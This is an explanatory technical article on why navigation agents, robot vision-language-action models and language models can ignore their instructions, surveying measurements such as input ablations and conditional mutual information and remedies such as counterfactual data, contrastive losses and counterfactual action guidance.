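# Making Language Models Depend on Their Instructions: Lessons from Navigation and Robot Agents

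## When an agent can ignore its instruction and still score well

Instruction following is the ability of an artificial agent to do what a person asks in ordinary language. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent moves through a simulated house or street according to directions such as "turn left at the piano". In robot manipulation, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a sentence into the movements of an arm. Large language models also receive instructions, and many now work as agents that operate software. Developers train all of these systems largely on examples of good behaviour, and all of them can score well while ignoring the instruction, by doing what people usually want in that situation.

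Researchers found this problem early in navigation and robotics, where an agent can often infer its task from its surroundings. They developed remedies, several of which have close counterparts for language models. How much the two fields can learn from each other depends on exactly what goes wrong, which we can state with basic probability.

### The blind policy and its ceiling

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent might take. An instruction-following policy has the form p(action | situation, instruction), where the situation is everything the agent has to go on apart from the instruction. *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampler* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to train navigators on paths missing from the original data, treats the situation as the current view plus the history of earlier views. An instruction-blind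 policy has the form p(action | situation). A network that takes the instruction as input can still be blind, because its output need not depend on that input.

Developers usually train such agents by imitation. They collect demonstrations, each with a situation, an instruction and the action an expert took, and adjust the network to make the expert's actions more probable. Nothing in this objective specifically rewards following the instruction. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that if the model can predict the right action without the instruction, it will ignore the instruction, a failure the paper calls posterior collapse. Its example is a picture of a chest of drawers, for which "open the drawer" is the obvious guess. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the way people gather robot data. An operator repeats one task many times in a fixed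 scene, so the scene predicts the instruction almost perfectly.

Suppose 100 situations come up equally often. In 90 of them only one instruction ever occurs. In the other 10, two instructions occur equally often and call for different actions. A blind policy, which ignores the instruction, gets the 90 right and guesses correctly half the time in the other 10, so it scores 95%. A developer could easily attribute the missing five points to clumsy grasping.

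If all 100 situations have two such instructions, the blind policy can score at most 50%. With ten equally common instructions per situation, it can score at most 10%. Arranging the data, the loss or the decoding so that an agent can't perform well without using the instruction is called forced conditioning. Each added instruction, together with the behaviour it calls for, is a counterfactual instruction. A paired-instruction test lowers the blind policy's best score further by giving the agent the same situation with each of two instructions and counting a success only if it gets both right. A blind policy that always picks the same action scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 25%.

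An agent that scores well above 50% on the balanced data must be using the instruction on that data. But balancing the data doesn't guarantee that training will get the agent above 50%. A high score also doesn't show that the agent has learned what the words mean, since a lookup table from a few familiar sentences to a few familiar routines would score as well.

An instruction can also become redundant as the agent acts. Once a robot arm is halfway to the oven, its position reveals the task. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark in which ten tasks share one scene. Three VLAs each completed over 90% of tasks when the instruction stayed the same, but when it changed partway through, average success at the new task was between 0.25 and 0.40. Some of that drop may reflect a lack of skill, because an arm already holding the wrong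 object has to do something no demonstration covered, and the paper attributes the problem to how little the tasks' trajectories overlap. But it also reports that existing policies tend to ignore the new instruction and continue the old task as if "conditioned on state alone". Balanced data at the start of an episode did not prevent this.

### Tests with one input removed

Navigation researchers found the problem by removing agents' inputs. The agents were small and weak by present standards, but the method has lasted. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) retrained published agents with zeros in place of the images, the language or both. One test was Room-to-Room, a dataset of written directions through scans of real homes. In houses absent from the training data, the full agent reached its goal 19.6% of the time, barely better than the 16.3% of a baseline that set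 off in a random direction. Without the directions, the agent's success rate was only three points lower, at 16.6%. Without the images, it was 22.1%, higher than the full agent's.

The result depended on how the agents were trained. They had learned only from steps along the expert's path. When agents practised on their own sampled moves instead, the full agent scored 21.8% in new houses, against 13.3% without directions. Dataset design mattered too. IQUAD, a question-answering dataset, randomised its scenes so that neither the picture nor the question would be enough on its own. The full model answered 88.3% of its questions correctly, against 43.5% from the scene alone and 41.7% from the question alone. On a second dataset without that randomisation, the full model scored 64.0%, against 48.8% from the question alone. Thomason and colleagues recommended that every later paper report both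 ablations.

In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested nine trained agents, without retraining them, by hiding selected words in their instructions. As a control, they hid an equal number of random words. Hiding direction words cut outdoor agents' success by 45% to 90% of its original value, compared with 8% to 23% for random words. Hiding object words hurt these agents less than hiding random words did. Indoor agents relied on both direction and object words. An agent may therefore use only part of its instruction, responding to "left" but almost ignoring "the red awning".

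Current robot models show the same pattern on a larger scale. Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instruction hidden throughout. On 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On the three parts of LIBERO where each scene has a single task, it succeeded between 86.0% and 99.6% of the time. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, the model with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time, but the one without them succeeded only 9.8% of the time, about the one in ten that the arithmetic above predicts for a policy that can't see the instruction.

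Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, instead removed the instruction from finished models. Average success across LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for one model, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for a third. These figures are harder to interpret because a blank instruction is itself an unfamiliar input, which may be why the third model failed. A more telling test gave the models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the task it had originally learned for that scene in 60.9%. The second figure measures default behaviour, meaning what a model does in a familiar situation regardless of the instruction.

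### A measure of dependence

Conditional mutual information puts a number on how much the instruction matters. It is the amount by which knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action, for someone who already knows the situation:

I(A; L | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, L)

A is the action, L is the instruction, S is the situation, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. In the example with 90 one-instruction situations, the instruction decides between two equally likely actions in a tenth of cases, so it provides 0.1 bits of information on average. If every situation had two instructions, it would provide 1 bit.

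On training data, this number is also the most a policy can lower its loss by using the instruction. The lowest possible loss is H(A | S) for a policy that ignores the instruction and H(A | S, L) for one that uses it, and the difference is the mutual information. *APT* (2026), a paper on pretraining robot policies, uses the same gap in its derivation. A model that ignores language stays at the vision-only loss, and only the remaining possible improvement trains it to use the words. Lian and colleagues add that the mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. If the scene determines the instruction, the gap is therefore zero, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

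The same quantity also describes how a trained policy behaves. Chen and colleagues estimated it by sampling a robot's actions at one moment under many different instructions. Across models and training variants, the estimate correlated at 0.74 with success after a mid-task switch. The quantity equals the average divergence between the policy's predictions with the instruction and its predictions without it. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) derives this equivalence for images instead of instructions. The predictions without the instruction are the policy's predictions averaged over all the instructions it might have received, which running the model on a blank prompt only approximates.

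### Sensitive, correct, and indifferent to wording

Mutual information cannot say whether the agent does the right thing. Three properties need separate tests.

Sensitivity means that the output changes when the instruction changes. *Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023) tested this by swapping "left" and "right" in navigation directions. The swap barely affected two agents that choose among complete candidate paths, whose success rates went from 55.90% to 56.07% and from 66.45% to 66.03%. Their success depended mostly on nouns, and the researchers suspect that seeing the whole path lets such an agent match the objects along it and ignore the other words. An agent that picks one step at a time fell from 62.75% to 46.70%, which is a good sign because success still meant reaching the original destination.

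Correctness means that the output changes in the way the instruction requires. Chen and colleagues found policies with high mutual information whose actions shifted with the prompt towards different wrong behaviours. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran failed robot episodes from the same start with the same random seed, adding a sentence of advice about what had gone wrong. In a parallel run they reversed the advice. Across three general-purpose VLAs, good advice rescued 12.8% of failures and reversed advice rescued 11.8%. Adding the advice evidently altered the outcome, since little else had changed, but its content made almost no difference. Retrying with a new seed and no advice rescued 28.2%.

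An agent may follow an instruction correctly and still fail the task. When Park and colleagues retrained VLAs on sentences describing each segment of a movement, the robots followed the direction stated in a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for controls and 50% by chance. But task success did not consistently rise. The researchers suggest that success on standard benchmarks depends too much on the scene and on luck to reflect the change.

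Paraphrase invariance means that the output stays the same when only the wording changes. Park and colleagues cite LIBERO-Para, a study in which rewording the instructions substantially lowered performance on LIBERO-Goal. A policy that cannot see the instruction succeeds at most one time in ten on that suite, so a model that has to use its instruction evidently does not have to understand it. Mutual information can even be misleading here, because a policy that behaves differently for "put the bowl on the plate" and "place the bowl on the plate" scores as more dependent on its instruction than one that treats them alike.

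### The same terms for language models

In a language model, the action is text, and the situation is whatever accompanies the instruction, such as a document, a conversation, or the state of a computer system. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Subtracting the logits computed without the instruction from those computed with it shows how much the instruction changed each token's log-probability, up to a constant that is the same for all tokens.

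Instruction tuning is a form of imitation learning that trains a model to make good responses more probable given their instructions, so the argument about blind policies also applies to it whenever the response can be predicted from the rest of the input.

Preference training starts from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to one instruction and mark the better one. In the older procedure, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, summarise it, developers fit a separate reward model to these choices and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate model. It defines the reward of response y to instruction x through the language model itself:

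r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

π is the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy from before training, and β a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart. With y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the other, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Strictly, the reward also contains a term that depends only on x, but it cancels because both responses answer the same instruction.

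The pair (x, y⁺) is the positive, and (x, y⁻) is an output negative, which pairs the same instruction x with a worse response. If annotators tend to favour clear, polite answers whatever the question, a model can lower the loss without using x. An instruction-swapped negative keeps the good response but pairs it with an instruction it does not fit. A blind model, which ignores the instruction, gives the response the same probability in both pairs, so it cannot reduce the loss on that comparison.

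## How navigation and robot agents are made to use their instructions

Researchers force agents to use their instructions in one of three ways. Some change the training data so that the same situation comes with several instructions, each with its own right action, which lowers the best score a policy can reach while ignoring the instruction. Others change the training objective so that the loss falls only if the model tells instructions apart. Others leave the trained model as it is and correct its actions while it runs.

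The approaches differ in what must be known about an instruction that nobody has demonstrated. Adding a training example requires someone or something to supply the action the instruction calls for. Using a loss that compares instructions requires only knowing that a recorded behaviour does not fit the wrong instruction. Correcting the model at run time requires no knowledge of the new task, but it can only strengthen a response the model already has.

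### New paths and new scenes

The houses in Room-to-Room contain more than 200,000 possible paths, but the training set describes only a small fraction of them, so navigation researchers looked for easy ways to create more examples. The 2018 Speaker-Follower system picked paths at random and used a second model, the speaker, to write an instruction for each one. The correct actions were already known because each instruction was written to fit an existing path.

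Adding random paths soon stops helping, so Fu and colleagues trained a sampler to find paths on which the navigator has a high loss, while the navigator trained to lower that loss. Their counterfactuals are new paths in familiar houses, each with a machine-written instruction. Most of the benefit came from adding paths rather than from choosing them with the sampler. In unfamiliar houses, one navigator reached its goal 29.9% of the time without added paths, 36.1% with random ones and 38.8% with the sampler's.

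*Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) changes the scene instead. A network called the creator estimates how much each visual element matters to the instruction, then replaces the unimportant ones with features from another house. The original instruction and path remain valid, so again nobody has to find a new action. The researchers also trained the speaker and the navigator together, with each trained to recover the other's input. The same navigator then succeeded 43.5% of the time in unfamiliar houses. Most of the gain came from the altered scenes, which alone raised success to 41.7%.

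Neither team measured how much its agents depended on the instruction, and a higher success rate alone doesn't show this. New paths through a familiar spot should increase the dependence, because several instructions then apply to the same view. New scenes are less certain to increase it, because each altered scene still comes with only one route. A policy that ignores the instruction could in principle memorise that route, although more scenes make this harder.

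*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) addresses nearly the reverse problem, in which an instruction triggers a familiar movement even though the scene has changed. It trains a policy on pairs of examples that share an instruction but show different scenes, so that each calls for a different action. Both examples in a pair are used in the same training update. This teaches the policy to base its actions on the scene. The pairs include no examples with a changed object, goal or action, but the trained models also improved on tests of such changes.

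### CAST: new instructions for old recordings

CAST adds new instructions to existing situations, so it needs the right action for each one. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can easily suggest something else a robot might do in a photographed scene, but it is much worse at producing the motor commands. Glossop and colleagues solved this by using a small vocabulary of simple commands to connect the VLM's suggestions to motor commands.

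The navigation method uses six commands: turn right, turn left, adjust right, adjust left, go forward and stop. A simple rule cuts each recorded drive wherever the robot's heading changes sharply and labels each piece with a command. Because the label comes from the movement, command and action always match, and a small policy trained on the pieces learns to follow its commands. At each cut, a vision-language model (VLM) receives the camera image and the existing labels, then proposes a different instruction the robot could have followed there, along with the matching command. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the VLM might propose going to a door on the left, with the command "turn left". The small policy then converts the command and the image into eight steps of movement. This gives a training example with a real image, a new instruction and a plausible action.

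Glossop and colleagues justify the design with a lower bound on the conditional mutual information between action and instruction. Write a for the action, ℓ for the instruction, o for the observation and c for the simple command. Since c is derived from a, it can't contain more information about ℓ than a does:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ I(c; ℓ | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

The first term on the right grows when one image comes with several commands, and the second shrinks when the full instruction determines the command. CAST is designed to increase the first and reduce the second. With six commands the bound cannot exceed log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, so it measures only the part of an instruction that decides between manoeuvres. The bound also describes the training data, and the researchers call its link to the trained policy heuristic.

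The pipeline produced 86,000 counterfactual action sequences for navigation and 500,000 counterfactual instructions with actions for manipulation. Eleven people judged 440 navigation labels and found about 70% of the counterfactual ones correct. Most errors were in how the movement related to the scene, and some of the invented endings would probably have caused a collision.

The comparison model, which the researchers call the standard VLA, learned from the same drives without the counterfactual examples. Its labels came from hindsight relabelling, which pairs each recorded drive with an instruction that the drive fulfilled. A VLM wrote these labels after viewing the drives, and the judges found about 60% of them correct. The comparison therefore shows what the new instructions and actions add to ordinary labelling.

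In navigation, the researchers gave a wheeled robot 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials each. They report that counterfactual training with CAST raised success by 27 percentage points, but their trial counts add up to a wider gap, with 68 successes out of 135 for the CAST model and 23 for the standard VLA. The gain was greatest for instructions such as "move along the white wall", where the CAST model succeeded in 27 of 45 trials and the standard model in 2. But the standard model succeeded in all five trials when told to pass a pillar on the left and in all five when told to pass it on the right, while the CAST model succeeded only once at each. A policy that ignored its instructions couldn't have done both from the same starting point, so the standard model evidently used its instructions in at least some places.

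The researchers also tried having a VLM choose among the six commands live, with the small policy carrying them out. This succeeded in only 26 of the 135 trials. They explain that the VLM can't know what a command will do until the robot has carried it out.

In the manipulation experiments, the researchers tested each model on a robot arm, with six tasks and ten trials per task. Without distractor objects, the standard VLA succeeded in 32 of 60 trials and the model trained with CAST in 35, so the extra data had not made the arm much more skilful. With distractors, the task could no longer be inferred from the scene alone, and the standard VLA fell to 19 successes. The researchers report 35 successes for the model trained with CAST and describe this as doubling the success rate, but the six tasks in their table add up to 32, a ratio of about 1.7.

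The standard VLA's results also look like default behaviour. With distractors present, it put the mushroom on the plate in eight of ten trials when asked to, but never in the pot or on the cloth. The researchers describe the arm as wavering between plausible actions. The model trained with CAST put the mushroom in the pot eight times and on the cloth twice, but it did worse than the standard VLA on the plate, succeeding only four times.

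CAST has no images of what the robot would have seen had it followed the new instruction, so it can train only on action sequences that begin at a real image. When a person walked in front of the robot, success fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night, often because the robot did not return to its task. The researchers suggest that the missing images or the model's slow reactions may be responsible.

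### Matching an instruction to its trajectory

A contrastive loss avoids the need to invent actions. It takes a recording, pairs it once with its own instruction and once with a wrong one, and rewards the model for telling the pairs apart. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, applied this to simulated agents that learn from a fixed collection of recordings with rewards. One network turns a trajectory τ, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, into a vector, and another does the same for an instruction l. The score f(τ, l) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. With l⁺ the recorded instruction and l⁻ one drawn at random from the collection, the loss is

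L = −E[ log σ(f(τ, l⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(τ, l⁻))) ]

E denotes an average over recordings, and σ is the same function as in the preference loss. The paper omits the leading minus sign, which is needed to minimise the loss in training. If the networks ignore the instruction, the right and wrong pairs get the same score, and the loss can't fall below 2 ln 2, about 1.39. If they score the right pair 1 and the wrong pair −1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

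The developer doesn't need to know what the wrong instruction l⁻ calls for, only that the trajectory τ doesn't carry it out. Drawing l⁻ at random doesn't guarantee this, since it may be a rewording of the right instruction. A more common problem is probably that the wrong instruction is too easy to reject. If a recording contains no red door, a network can reject "open a red door" from the scenery without considering what the agent did. The network can lower the loss by using any link between the instruction and the trajectory, including its scenery, but the goal is for the instruction to affect what the agent does in a given scene. To force that dependence, the wrong instruction has to be one the agent could have carried out in the same scene.

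Xie and colleagues tested DAIL on BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "put the yellow key next to a green ball". On tasks absent from training, their agent succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the learning algorithm they built on. DAIL also estimates the full distribution of future reward instead of its average. Each change helped on its own, with the matching loss reaching 77.3% and the distributional estimate 75.1%. On walking tasks from ALFRED, a simulator of household chores, the agent succeeded 56.8% of the time in validation, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative.

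These gains do not show that the loss stopped agents from ignoring their instructions. The researchers motivate the method with a different problem, in which a few recorded demonstrations are spread across many instructions. They trained an agent on 1,024 recordings with ten possible goals and up to 512 arbitrary codes for those goals. It did well with fewer than 16 codes but worse as the number grew, and doubling the network's size did not help. On the unseen BabyAI tasks, two other imitation methods with contrastive objectives, BC-Z and GRIF, scored 57.9% and 71.2%, below the 74.1% for plain imitation. Xie and colleagues attribute this to poor-quality recordings in the data.

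*Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) went further towards paraphrase invariance. It compared instructions with each other and trajectories with each other. Rewordings of an instruction were treated as equivalent to the original, and versions with steps shuffled or repeated as different. Slightly longer routes between the same two points also counted as equivalent, while long detours counted as different. The method gave less weight to easy comparisons and removed suspected false negatives.

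On Room-to-Room, the method raised the best navigator's success on the test houses only from 63% to 64%. On R4R, a variant with longer routes, success in unfamiliar houses rose from 41.2% to 44.4%. But the agents kept only slightly closer to the described routes, with one measure staying at 39.6 and another rising from 36.8 to 37.4. That is unsurprising, because comparing paths with paths does not penalise a navigator for choosing the same path when given a wrong instruction.

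### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, the benchmark behind the earlier finding that π0.5 usually performs the task it learned for a scene even when told to do another. It has 50 new tasks in scenes laid out like LIBERO's. Some name a different object or location, some require several steps, and some involve objects absent from the models' final training. For each instruction, the benchmark records whether the gripper touches the named object (grounding) and whether the robot completes the task (success). It records the same for the task the robot originally learned in that scene.

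One experiment suggests that the models' default behaviour was suppressing skills they had. When the researchers removed the familiar object from the scene and repeated the same instructions, average success across three VLAs rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. In the language-removal test described earlier, one of the three, OpenVLA-OFT, fell only from 98.4% to 98.2% on the part of LIBERO that varies the object, but from 97.9% to 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal.

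Counterfactual Action Guidance predicts two actions at each step, one with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

If ω is 1, the result is the model's ordinary action, and larger values push the action further in the direction the instruction suggests. Suppose a robot would move 10 mm to the right without an instruction, towards the cup it usually fetches. When told to take the cup on the left, it moves 4 mm to the right. The instruction therefore shifts the action 6 mm to the left, and ω multiplies that shift. With ω = 1.5 the robot moves 1 mm to the right, and with ω = 3 it moves 8 mm to the left. If the model predicts the same action with and without the instruction, changing ω has no effect.

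Fang and colleagues motivate the method with Bayes' rule, P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o). The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. Guidance tries to give the second factor more weight. But the method subtracts predicted movements instead of probabilities, and they describe it as a heuristic. Developers of language models apply the same subtraction to token scores.

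Developers can get the prediction without an instruction by removing the language input from the same VLA, with no additional training, or by training a separate vision-action model that never receives instructions. For π0.5, the first method raised grounding by 9.7 points, from 30.8% to 40.5%, and success by 3.6 points. The second raised grounding by 15.5 points and success by 8.5 points. The table gives average success on LIBERO-CF in per cent, for the new task and for the old one the robot was not asked to do.

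| Model | New task: no guidance | New task: training-free | New task: separate model | Old task: no guidance | Old task: training-free | Old task: separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 41.0 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 31.1 |

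Guidance reduced the robot's default behaviour more than it increased the instructed behaviour. With π0, the separate model cut completion of the old task by 19.2 points but raised completion of the new one by only 0.8 points. Even the best π0.5 variant completed the old task more often than the new one. Setting ω too high also made the robot's movements less accurate.

Hiding the instruction at random during training, as developers of image generators commonly do, lets one model make both predictions. But it also made the robot ignore its instructions more. On the spatial tasks, π0.5 trained and guided in this way completed 3.7% of the new tasks, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary model without guidance, and did the old task 86.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that hiding the instruction during training weakens the model's dependence on it.

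They also tested the separate-model version on a real robot arm. For each scene, they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each alternative, or none if the object was meant to be unfamiliar. Guidance raised grounding by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 points on average. In one scene, the arm had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, it often moved both. Guidance made it more likely to stop after the apple.

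Another experiment compared guidance with extra demonstrations on four alternative tasks. Each condition had 40 trials, ten per task. With no demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 3 times without guidance and 8 times with it. One demonstration of each task raised these numbers to 8 and 20, and two raised them to 22 and 30. Adding a second demonstration therefore helped slightly more than adding guidance to the first, and doing both helped most. Without a demonstration, the robot never succeeded at three of the four tasks, even with guidance, which is consistent with the researchers' warning that guidance can't create a missing skill. Guidance also lengthened each prediction from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the separate model nearly doubled memory use.

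### What the remedies share and where they fail

All three remedies rely on the difference between two instructions given in the same situation. Counterfactual data adds examples of that difference to the training set, but it fails if the invented action is wrong or the example misses the moment when the instructions call for different actions. A matching loss trains the model to tell which instruction fits the situation, but it fails if the scenery alone is enough to reject the wrong one. Guidance amplifies the instruction's effect on the model's prediction, so it fails if the instruction no longer has any effect.

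Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, explain when this happens. They consider states that make the instruction redundant by revealing the current task, such as an arm already reaching for one of two bowls. Let g(s) be the task that state s reveals. From any policy π, one can construct a deaf policy that replaces the instruction with g(s) in every such state:

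π_deaf(a | s, l) = π(a | s, g(s))

In ordinary demonstrations the instruction always matches g(s), so a policy that uses the instruction has the same loss as one that uses only g(s), and training can't favour the first. Only data in which the instruction changes during the task can separate the two.

The experiments fit the proof. In one pair of tasks, the robot had to fetch one of two identical bowls. π0 and π0.5 followed all 80 changes of instruction given at the start, but only 2 of 80 given 15 steps later, well before the gripper closed. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 followed 12 of 48 changes to a different object at step 20. When only the object's destination changed, π0.5 followed every change up to step 40, because its movements had not yet revealed the destination. At a late change in the bowl task, the model's attention to the instruction was still 92% of its level at the start, but its movement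 made only 13% of the required correction.

On late changes like these, the methods the researchers group as inference-time remedies succeeded at most 11.2% of the time, and a method that steers the arm's motion without relocating the arm succeeded at most 33.1%. Returning the arm to its starting pose and beginning again succeeded 83.8% of the time for π0 and 90.0% for π0.5. Moving the arm to a state from which the new task normally proceeds, then letting the unmodified policy continue, succeeded 93.1% of the time with either model. A version of π0.5 trained on recordings in which the task changes succeeded 92.1% of the time without being moved. The researchers had also altered this model so that the instruction reached its actions only through a dedicated token, and ordinary imitation training on the same recordings did significantly worse. CAST's invented endings branch off partway through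 a drive, so they may supply some of the same kind of data for navigation. Moving the arm into the new task needs no further training, but it does need states from successful runs of that task.

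## Whether language models ignore their instructions

Robots with a familiar task often carry it out whatever people tell them to do. Language models have familiar tasks too, but a wrong answer from one can have more causes. Suppose a user supplies a drily humorous restaurant review, full of praise, and asks the model to classify its sentiment and return the opposite label. The right output is "negative". A model that outputs "positive" may have failed in any of four ways:

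- The instruction had no effect. The model gives "positive" a probability of 98%, just as it would if the user had never asked for the opposite.
- The model registered the instruction, but its default behaviour won. The request lowered the probability of "positive" from 98% to 60%, which still makes it the likeliest output.
- A rewording changed the answer. The model outputs "negative" when asked for "the opposite sentiment" but "positive" when asked for "the incorrect sentiment label".
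- The model could not do the task. It mistook the humour for complaint, reversed its own verdict as asked, and so arrived at "positive".

A language model's failure resembles the navigation failure only when the instruction has no effect or habit outweighs it. A model whose answer changes with the wording is using its instruction, and the usual remedy is to train it on reworded instructions. A model that can't do the task needs more skill.

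*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) offers a hypothesis about how habit wins inside a robot model. When the instruction names object A but the robot always picks up object B, the paper supposes that the model's internal representation of each object contains its appearance plus certain tags. The named object carries an instruction tag I, and the habitual object carries a prior tag P. Under the instruction to take A, the representations are therefore

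A: v_A + I  B: v_B + P

where v stands for appearance. The robot takes B because P dominates. The instruction has reached the right place in the model and still loses.

Telling the four failures apart takes extra measurements. Asking for the ordinary label shows whether the model can classify the review at all. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions, tests ability by checking whether an answer is of the kind requested, even if it is wrong, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Trying several wordings of the same request shows whether the failure depends on wording. Few studies report the model's probabilities with and without the instruction, which are needed to tell whether the instruction had no effect or was too weak to overcome the model's habit.

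A model can also fail to follow an instruction that it is able to follow. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models a formatting instruction together with a second task, such as a maths problem, a trivia question or an article to summarise. Compliance fell steadily as the second task became harder when the instruction appeared naturally in the prompt, but stayed between 90% and 100% when the prompt made the instruction more prominent.

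### The same question with a conflicting instruction

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested the open Qwen3.5 models at five sizes, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They gave each model the same input under two instructions, changing only the opening line of the prompt. The standard instruction was to give the usual answer, and the conflicting one was to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite sentiment of a text, or double the answer to a word problem. Each of these three tasks had three datasets and three wordings of each instruction.

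The researchers scored every answer against the original truth, so a model that ignores the conflicting instruction looks accurate. Their instruction-following failure rate is

P(conflicting-instruction answer = truth | standard-instruction answer = truth)

The condition after the bar restricts the count to items the model can solve, which largely excludes cases where it lacks the ability. On one sentiment dataset, the 27B model output the true label for 9.99% of texts under the conflicting instruction, but its failure rate was only 2.74%. Most of the other true labels were for texts it had also misclassified under the standard instruction. With two labels, misclassifying a text and then reversing the label as instructed gives the true label, as with the restaurant review.

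The table gives the failure rate in per cent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
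| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (news) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

On RACE-Middle, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, the smallest model answered 70.15% of questions correctly under the standard instruction and the largest answered 95.01%. An ordinary benchmark would show a moderate gap between them. Their failure rates were 95.72% and 4.15%, so in a paired-instruction test the smallest would succeed about 3% of the time and the largest about 91%.

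The improvement with size isn't smooth. Farajidizaji and Raina single out MultiArith, a set of 180 word problems. The 27B model solved 97.04% of them under the standard instruction but returned the undoubled answer to 17.73% of those it could solve, compared with 5.19% for the 9B model. Some of this rise could come from the formula, since it counts only the problems a model could solve and the 9B model solved only 78.33%. The figures for the two smallest models mean little here because each is based on fewer than 20 solved problems per wording. Larger models did worse on some other datasets too. The 2B model failed more often than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice datasets, and the 9B model failed more often than the 4B model on two of the three sentiment datasets.

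Much of the trouble with mid-sized models comes from how the instruction is worded. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9B model averaged 57.29% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.46 points. A spread that large means the best and worst wordings differed by more than 80 points, so the model almost entirely ignored the instruction in one wording and mostly followed it in another. The 27B model's standard deviation was 1.28 points. The researchers also found that sensitivity to wording was greatest between 4B and 9B, where models go from ignoring the conflicting instruction to following it.

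The failure rate measures how often a model shows its default behaviour, much like the share of trials in which a robot completed its old task, and not whether the model followed the instruction. A model that returns three times the answer instead of twice is not counted as failing, and one that picks multiple-choice options at random is counted as failing only a quarter of the time. The rate also does not distinguish an instruction that had no effect from one whose effect was too weak to override the default. For the multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina could have distinguished the two by comparing the model's scores for each option letter under the two instructions, but although they had these scores, they report only the highest-scoring letter. They say that their metrics show when models fail but not why.

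The test was also harsh in one respect, because the models had to find the right answer and reverse it before writing anything. The researchers switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks they took the answer from the first token. The results cover one family of models, the largest of which is small compared with the leading commercial systems.

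### Requests that go against training habits

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, tests larger models on requests that training data rarely contains. Its designers had worked with the people who write example responses for instruction tuning, and noticed that they follow conventions such as giving correct answers, formatting them well and commenting code. The designers listed these conventions and inverted them. One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique with no paragraphs and no list. Another asks why we stop at red lights, in exactly three sentences with one, two and three typing errors respectively. A third gives ten easy questions and asks the model to get only five right.

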